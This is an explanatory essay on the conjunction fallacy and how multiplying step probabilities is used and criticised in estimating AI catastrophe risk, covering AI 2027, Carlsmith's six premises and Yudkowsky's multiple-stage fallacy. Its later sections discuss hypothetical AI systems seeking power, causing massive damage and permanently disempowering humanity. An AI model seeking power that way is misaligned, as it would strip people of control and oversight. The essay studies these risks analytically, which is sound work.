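# The conjunction fallacy and the dispute over conjunctive arguments about AI risk

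## What the conjunction experiments found

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it, and the best-known example is their problem about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The problem asks whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

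Most people choose the second answer, which cannot be right. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found similar errors among doctors and professional forecasters. People on both sides of the argument over whether AI could cause a catastrophe now cite the result.

The second answer is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Suppose that 5 out of 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, and that perhaps 4 of those 5 are active feminists. Even if all 5 were, there would be only as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, never more. These figures are invented, but the result holds for any figures. The problem is useful to psychologists because they can identify a wrong answer without knowing how likely Linda is to work in a bank.

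### The rules, with 100 women

We can use the same 100 imaginary women to define a few terms. Suppose 60 of them are active feminists, including the 4 who are also bank tellers.

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true ("A and B"). Here 4 women in 100 are both bank tellers and feminists, so that conjunction has a probability of 4%. Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone. A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true ("A or B"), and it can never be less probable than A alone or B alone. Here the disjunction has a probability of 61%, because the 60 feminists and 5 bank tellers include 4 women counted twice, leaving 61 different women.

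A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability of B given A is written P(B|A). Since 4 of the 5 bank tellers are feminists, the probability that one of these women is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, is 80%. But the probability that she is a bank teller, given that she is a feminist, is only 4 in 60, or about 7%.

The chain rule connects the two ideas. The probability that all steps happen is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it:

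P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

For the first two steps this gives 5% × 80% = 4%, which matches the count. If 1 of the 4 feminist bank tellers also cycles to work, the third factor is 25% and the product falls to 1%. Multiplying 5% by 60%, the share of feminists among all 100 women, would give 3% for the first two steps. That is too low because bank tellers in this group are more often feminists than the other women are. Multiplying each event's overall probability works only when the events are independent.

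### Making the error hard to commit

Tversky and Kahneman first hid the two statements in a list of eight, which also included statements that Linda was a schoolteacher and that she sold insurance. Undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked the list by probability, and 89% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

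Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap. When people didn't, the psychologists tried a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations". They showed 142 undergraduates only the two statements, and 85% still chose the conjunction. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so for another 75 students the psychologists added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement. The error rate fell to 57%. When 60 students were asked which statement they would rather bet on, for an imaginary $10, 56% chose the conjunction.

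Training in statistics did reduce the error when the comparison was easy to see. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the conjunction higher on a nine-point scale, compared with 82% of undergraduates using the same scale. Training seems not to have changed the intuition, since the doctoral students had made the error with the longer list, but it helped people recognize that the conjunction rule determines the answer.

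Expertise in the subject itself gave no such protection. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital internists short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery, and had them rank possible symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

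Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy by representativeness, which is how well a case matches the typical member of a category, or how well an outcome fits what one would expect from a person or a situation. In their view, people asked for a probability judge this fit instead. Linda fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller", and an added detail can improve the fit even though it can never raise the probability. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rankings by probability. When the psychologists replaced the personality sketch with just "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

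### Floods, Poland and the forecasters

A story about the future can gain the same kind of fit when a detail supplies a cause. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, on a scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of them judged a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that causes a flood with the same toll. The first group's average was 2.2% and the second's 3.1%, although the first event covers the second and every other deadly flood on the continent. (These are geometric means: multiply the *n* answers together and take the *n*th root, which keeps a few very high guesses from dominating.)

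That July they repeated the exercise with 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its geometric mean was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with the same suspension, and its geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The gap was smaller for a second pair of questions, where the geometric mean was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop along with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

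Responses to a problem about heart attacks suggest that the causal link causes much of the error. Students were told that a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the detail about age concerned an unrelated Mr. G. instead, the error rate fell to 29%.

The forecasting result is the one closest to arguments about future catastrophes, but no forecaster saw both versions, so the inconsistency is between two groups rather than within any one person's judgments. It is also unclear from the figures which group was nearer the truth. Those who read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the others may have failed to think of a way relations could collapse. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both possibilities when they warned about scenarios, concluding that people overrate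 events that fit a story, underrate events that don't, or do some of each.

### What "probable" and "and" mean

The main objection is that many of these people made no error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that "probable" has nonmathematical everyday senses, such as "plausible" or "credible". Listeners also assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. Linda's life story is irrelevant on the mathematical reading, because the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. A cooperative listener therefore looks for a reading that makes the story relevant. If the listener takes "probable" to mean "plausible", "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer.

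To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich answer the Linda problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical paraphrase. Other students heard about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers, feminists, or both. None of 20 students made the error in one study and 3 of 23 did in another, compared with 82% to 88% with the usual wording. The word "probability" seemed to matter more than the mention of 200 women, since 67% erred when the researchers described the 200 women but still asked for a "probability", and 16% erred when they left out the number 200 but asked "how many".

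Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. In another test, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final but win the match than to lose the first set. A separate group judged which possible match results fit each description, and nearly all of them read the descriptions in the standard logical way.

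A third test avoided the word "probability". Students could bet on a short run of red and green faces of a die, or on the same run with one extra green at the front. The longer run's mix of colours is closer to that of the die, which had four green faces and two red, but the longer run can never come up without the shorter one. With a real $25 at stake, 65% bet on the longer run. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that the students may have ignored the order of the colours and bet on the numbers of reds and greens, in which case the longer run is the better bet.

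That reply explains the die result fairly well. It is harder to extend to the forecasters, who marked a percentage on a scale and saw only one version of the question, so they had no second version to misread. It also doesn't account for another version of the health survey, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage "both are over 55 years old and have had" one. Neither question contains the word "probable", and "both" leaves little doubt about what "and" means, yet 65% of 147 students gave the second group the higher figure. They had not simply estimated the percentage of over-55s who had had a heart attack either, because students asked for that figure directly gave an average of 59%, compared with 45% for the second group.

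A small change to the survey question prevented most of the errors. When students were told that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many belonged in each group, only 25% made the error. The rate dropped to 11% when students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals makes people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed the effect of counts in the Linda problem mostly to the removal of an ambiguous word. Both explanations could be right, and under either one the error depends heavily on how the question is asked.

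### Joint tests and replications

The two camps later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked participants to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to a group. Each participant judged only one group, which was bank tellers, feminists or the combination. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both. He expected the clumsier wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

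Hertwig and Kahneman were each right some of the time. When participants also estimated the number of high school teachers, their average estimates were 24.6 for bank tellers and about 40 for the combination, whether the wording was "and" or "and are". Without the teachers, "and" still produced an effect (30.4 for the combination against 21.4 for bank tellers), but with "and are" the effect disappeared (21.8 for the combination). With five extra categories, it returned for both wordings. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override representativeness. The extra categories apparently lead people to compare, which makes them more likely to judge by fit.

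A larger replication supports Kahneman on the wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They asked 1,032 people online to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, without extra categories. The average estimate was 9.87 for bank tellers. For feminist bank tellers it was 18.80 with "and" and 19.55 with "and are", so the clearer wording made no difference, even though it had worked in the same set-up in 2001. The effect did not appear for a second character, James, a bohemian dropout. Participants estimated 18.38 Republicans and around 15 Republican artists, consistent with the conjunction rule. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James resembles an artist less strongly than Linda resembles a feminist.

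The error rate among individuals is less settled than the well-known 85% figure suggests. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, a set of economic experiments, found significantly lower rates than in 1983 when participants had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far lower rates when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. In preregistered studies, Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, had British psychology students rate each statement from 0 to 100. On Linda, 37% of 82 students made the error in the first study. In the second, 45% of 130 did, up from 19% before they read her description, so the description still induced the error, as Tversky and Kahneman said it does, but only in a minority of students.

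Marshall and Meins also gave the same students a problem that didn't involve personality. A single player has a 25% chance of drawing a chip of the winning colour. A rival team has two players, one with a 75% chance and one with a 25% chance, and both must draw the right colour, which by the chain rule happens about 19% of the time. In the two studies, 60% and 55% of the students rated the team more likely to win. When both team members had a 25% chance, the figures dropped to roughly 30% and 43%. It seems that one likely step can make a whole sequence look more likely than it is, even to people who have all the numbers.

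## The case for counting the steps

A detailed story about the future is a conjunction of many claims, and the experiments suggest that readers should look for separate support for each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave this advice on a blog in September 2007. He is now one of the best-known opponents of estimating AI risk by multiplying steps, but few people have explained better why added details should make a story less believable.

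In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked how the forecasters in the experiment about Poland and a break in Soviet-American relations could have done better, when each saw only one of the two questions. He thought the word "and" should have alarmed them. They could also have tried to think of reasons for a break in relations, since the shorter statement covers a break for any reason.

In another experiment, 68% of people thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than to support unwed mothers. They seemed to average an implausible claim with a plausible one. Yudkowsky suggested adding the improbabilities instead, measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the funding cut counts for 1 bit (a 1 in 2 chance) and the support for unwed mothers counts for 4 (1 in 16), the pair counts for 5 bits, or 1 in 32. This is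 the chain rule in another form, so it works only if the second probability is conditional on the first event.

Yudkowsky applied the same test to futurists. If a futurist describes a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China rejects an arms-control agreement and an arms race follows, the test is to ask how the futurist knows it will be China. Evidence that the weapons are possible would not support that detail, even though the story presents everything together.

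### The objection to AI 2027

Critics have raised this objection to *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI development. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he worked on it with Eli Lifland, a researcher with a record of accurate forecasts. In the darker of its two endings, AI systems at a fictional company keep getting better at AI research and wipe out humanity by 2035.

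In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the scenario reminded him of the Linda problem. He called it a "house of improbable longshots" and complained that it included no probabilities. He then supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance that all eight happen is 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of a takeover like the one in the scenario within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

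The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A catastrophe could happen in the way the story describes or in some other way, so its probability is a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe as in the story) + P(catastrophe in any other way)

Marcus estimated only the first term. The second could be tiny or large, and nothing in the calculation limits it. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is far less likely than 4 in 100 billion, yet the chance that the top card is red is 50%. As the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Burdensome details* puts it, "all the details you make no claim about can be summed over".

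People who take *AI 2027* seriously have not necessarily committed the conjunction fallacy. They would commit it if they gave a 10% chance to the exact route to human extinction it describes and a 5% chance to extinction by any route. Someone who gives the scenario 0.001% and extinction 20% has obeyed the conjunction rule. That person may still have overestimated the chance of extinction because the scenario made it easy to imagine, but showing that requires evidence about extinction, which the scenario's low probability doesn't provide.

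Kokotajlo and his co-authors never claimed that events would follow their scenario. He wrote that the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Co-author Scott Alexander, quoted in Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, wanted something concrete enough that people would call it wrong and write their own. The team also described the scenario as their best guess, which helps explain why Marcus read it as a forecast. But when there are many possible paths, even the most likely one can be very improbable.

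The story's speed is easier to criticize. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that the story was built by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which tends to produce schedules that are too short. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking six. Adding up the most likely durations gives ten months, but the project would take 25 months on average and has less than a 3% chance of finishing in ten. As far as MIRI's reviewer knew, nobody involved in *AI 2027* expected events to move as fast as they do in the story.

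Errors about the route or the date may matter little if the outcome is easier to predict. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on this idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes its own takeover story. They offer the story as one illustration and are confident only about how such stories end. Similarly, a chess beginner playing a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, though nobody could list the moves beforehand. The comparison applies only if AI would have a similar advantage over people, and critics can reject that premise without mentioning the story.

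A delay has a less obvious effect. The NESS (2026), a skeptics' blog, called criticism of the timeline small and asked whether adding 20 years would make anyone feel much better. The extra years might be reassuring, because people could use them to make AI safer. Marcus thought people would have years, if not decades, longer to prepare than the scenario assumed.

His calculation would put an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe if every route to it needed all eight developments. Some of the obstacles he mentions, such as making AI agents reliable, probably stand in the way of most routes. Others are specific to this story, including the particular political choices and a technique called "neuralese recurrence", which lets AI systems reason in a richer form than text. A count used to estimate the risk of catastrophe should leave those out.

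### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make such a count while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

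He divided the argument into six premises. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, as the chain rule requires, so the calculation doesn't treat the steps as independent. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
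| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
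| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the difficulty of building safe systems, Carlsmith worried that current training methods reward good behaviour without giving developers direct control over a system's goals. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems. On the loss of human power, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Damage on that scale falls far short of humans permanently losing power, although a world in which it had happened would be in serious trouble.

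Carlsmith invited readers to replace his numbers with their own. A reader who is sure the technology will arrive by 2070 can change the first figure to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. He also tried high and low values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith gave three warnings about this method. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises automatically lowers the final probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

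To check for the second problem, and possibly the first, he redid the estimate with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote the argument in terms of things going well. These checks are weak, as he more or less admitted, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to make the versions agree.

Carlsmith defends splitting a claim into parts on the grounds that the alternatives have problems too. An argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things must be true. The single claim "AI takes over by 2070", for example, requires that someone builds a capable enough system, that the system seeks power, and that every attempt to stop it fails. Finding a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better. Soares and others have argued that the method itself pushes estimates down,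 but Carlsmith thought that abandoning it was no solution.

Forecasters sometimes split questions up for the same reason. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter said that geopolitical forecasters tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen. Their estimates tend to fall when they consider, for instance, not just how likely a clash is but how likely it is to lead to a war. The commenter added that people can also make the opposite mistake, by listing several paths to an outcome and concluding too quickly that it must be likely.

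The third warning means that 5% is a lower bound, even if every number in the table is right. Carlsmith thought that other cases, such as systems built out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives or systems deployed by accident, might add a percentage point or two. In the discussion of the draft, he doubted that they made up more than half the risk, and if they made up half, the total would be about 10%. So his product has the same logical limit as Marcus's, but Carlsmith chose premises that most routes would share and estimated what he had left out.

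In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. Expecting the technology sooner could not explain the whole change, since even certainty about the first premise gives only 7.9% with his other figures unchanged. He must have raised the probabilities of some later premises as well, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit them.

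*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* introduces Carlsmith's abridged version for the Oxford University Press book *Essays on Longtermism* and quotes its conclusion, which again puts the risk above 10%. The version published in 2025 has the same six premises and 2070 deadline.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own estimates. The lowest was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Soares. Seven of the twelve were below Carlsmith's original 5%.

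Soares reached his figure with three steps instead of six. He gave an 85% chance that the technology would arrive by 2070, a 95% chance that making it safe would be much harder than making it attractive to use, and a 95% chance of catastrophe after that. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about the six premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares their median answers from May 2023 with his original figures and those of two reviewers, Thorstad and Kokotajlo.

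| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology arrives | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safety much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
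| Stated overall estimate | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and two premises account for most of that gap. Carlsmith's probability that safety will be much harder is 400 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humanity will lose power is 80 times Thorstad's, which together make a 32,000-fold difference. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive.

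Thorstad explains some of his doubts in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power would help with nearly all of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. An AI system might likewise have goals that power would help with, but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

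Thorstad also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused, in a hypothetical case, to give people tumours in order to cure cancer faster. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match its behaviour when it has real power. The bank example is stronger and is a good reason to ask for a better argument for the premise. But it doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%, which requires confidence that the problem will be manageable, not just doubt about the case for worrying.

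Kokotajlo's column shows that a long list of steps doesn't have to produce a low probability. He gave every premise at least 75%, and the product is 44%. His stated estimate was higher, at 65%, and he was among the reviewers who worried that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low.

The superforecasters found the first half of Carlsmith's argument more convincing than he did. Multiplying their first three medians gives about 42%, twice his 21%. Their last three give only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought humanity would almost certainly avoid permanently losing power even if the first three premises were true. As Carlsmith pointed out, the last premise is also partly a question of values, because it depends on how bad it would be for humans to lose power to AI, and forecasting skill may not help much in judging that.

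Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans in all areas) would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their records on such long-range questions were less proven.

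Other experienced forecasters have given much higher numbers. The newsletter Future Matters reported in 2022 that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe from a misaligned AI takeover at 25% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate was 1% by 2070, and the extra 30 years would have to add a great deal of risk to explain the difference.

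## The case that multiplying steps understates the risk

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1 in 64, so Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. With two stages left at 50% each, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, but the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

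In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the forecast to attack a style of argument he had earlier called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". Someone making this kind of argument lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Yudkowsky thought this could make almost anything look improbable.

Trump's victory doesn't show by itself that Silver's 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. It does favour higher forecasts, because a forecast of 12% would have given the result six times the probability, but one result can't settle which figure was reasonable in August 2015. Silver made a similar point in a May 2016 review of his own mistakes, which Business Insider summarized in *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident,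 and thought the main problem might have been that they were "educated guesses" without a statistical model behind them. He had already moved to 12% or 13% by early January, before any state had voted, according to Fortune (2016). Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. If Wang is right, ignoring the evidence hurt Silver's forecasts more than multiplying did.

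Yudkowsky's argument rests on the gap between 25% and 74%, and he allowed that a low starting figure might have been sensible. With the first four stages at 50% each, correcting the chance of passing the last two from 25% to 74% would have raised that figure only from 1.6% to 4.6%.

### What goes wrong in the multiplication

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 at every stage. A candidate who has won four times is likely to be stronger than he first seemed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is unusually strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is ordinary, with a 45% chance of passing each. Judged in advance, his chance at any single stage is 50%, just as Silver had it. But his chance of passing all six is

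0.10 × 0.95⁶ + 0.90 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 8%

which is five times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 68%, because by then he is probably one of the strong ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how 50% can be right for every stage taken alone and badly wrong as a conditional probability. Yudkowsky thought that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't raise the later ones enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

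The second fault is to treat a stage as necessary when other routes could lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Trump's case, but it can matter a great deal for AI, as it did in Marcus's calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying one set of factors, such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access, hides the differences between routes to disaster.

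The third is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities, which Carlsmith also later warned about. For the markets' 74% to be right, Trump needed roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky remarked that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. Someone who refuses to go above 80% on any step will give a ten-step outcome at most an 11% chance, even if it is nearly certain to happen, and a skeptic who wants a lower answer can always add more steps.

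Splitting survival into many steps can exaggerate a danger, just as splitting a catastrophe into many steps can understate it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI. In reply, a MIRI researcher imagined estimating humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next 100 years. An estimate of 99% for a distant year such as 2093 might feel reasonable, but 99% for every year implies a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century. Bentham's Bulldog had said that each stage's probability was conditional on the earlier stages, but the researcher answered that saying so doesn't guarantee that the numbers reflect it.

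### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it committed the first two faults at length and invited the third.

Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics organization going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He saw only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability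 would make him sign up, so he was not looking for a low answer.

Kaufman conceded part of the third charge. His first version had given the catch-all categories for unnamed problems a combined 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and take in what they would mean. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained that, by Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that also made most of the later failures less likely. Few people could make that adjustment properly across 30 probabilities.

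Kaufman still thought the method was good in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many of the people who see an offer will go on to buy, and he said it works much better there than guessing the final share directly. But a business can measure its conditional rates, instead of imagining them, by counting how many people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has such counts for cryonics or AI takeovers. More relevant evidence comes from a forecaster, quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, who recalled that top forecasters at the Good Judgment Project used the method "all the time". That project's forecasters could check the answers to their questions, though, so they could find out when their steps had led to a bad estimate.

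Several commenters objected to the name because calling the method a fallacy lets a critic dismiss a list of stages without finding a mistake in it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later joked that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", which is to think that the chain rule of probability is false. He agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had found a real problem, which he described as treating optional stages as required, or forgetting what a person would have learned by the time the earlier stages had come true. Someone who alleges the fallacy should therefore be able to name the optional stage or the probability that is too low.

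### Soares on Carlsmith's estimate

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was much higher. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the multi-step method. If people try to look reasonably uncertain, they put each step near 50%, which pushes the probability of all *n* steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had used both a six-step and a three-step version, and his 5% fell between those two numbers.

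That match is weak evidence. If Carlsmith had a habit of answering 50%, his three-step version would have given 12.5%, but it gave 5% again. The agreement between his versions doesn't rule out such a habit either, because he had aimed for it.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of things going well. Soares replied that this changed nothing, because if catastrophe requires all six premises, humanity escapes when any one of them fails, which makes survival a disjunction. If each premise has a 50% probability, the chance of catastrophe is 1/64 and the chance of escape is 63/64, which is the same estimate written another way. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the restatement to address a different problem, the feeling that it is virtuous to be skeptical and give claims low probabilities.

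Soares wanted people who had estimated catastrophe step by step to do the same with survival as the conjunction, and then to reconcile the two answers. In his example, to survive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that took the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers.

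Carlsmith found this helpful, but doubted that survival needed all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity were certain to survive when all three conditions held, and had a 30% chance when any of them failed, its overall chance of survival would be 46%, about twice Soares's illustrative figure. Soares's list has the same weakness that critics found in Carlsmith's if some of its items are optional.

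Soares's own estimate was 77% when he multiplied three probabilities and 69% when he multiplied six (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%). He had guessed that six steps would give a lower answer. He took the result as a sign that he was prone to the fallacy too, and thought the true risk was higher than either figure. But his two answers differ by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differ by about 70, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and how people will respond to it.

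The clearest example of correlated steps in the exchange involves the premise that power-seeking AI would cause over $1 trillion of damage and the next premise, that humanity would then lose power permanently. Soares thought few AI systems could cause that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about changing his number. Raising his probability for the second premise from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%, still far below 77%.

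They also disagreed about what people would do after a smaller disaster. Soares compared it to COVID-19, a warning that cost $10 trillion but that he didn't expect to end risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an attack might change things, but he didn't expect an AI capable of it to stop there.

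### Which arguments have many steps?

Carlsmith's general answer was that some arguments really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that a person will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Nobody should object to multiplying the probabilities of those steps. A good breakdown should show as many separate requirements as the argument has, and no more. He thought the AI argument had at least two: someone must build the technology, and it must then kill everyone. He considered three close to the minimum.

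If several steps share a cause, he suggested making the cause a premise. For Trump, the premise could be that he was a very effective campaigner, with a separate allowance for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't. The 8% calculation above works this way. It still involves multiplying, but nobody has to imagine how four victories would change their opinion of the candidate.

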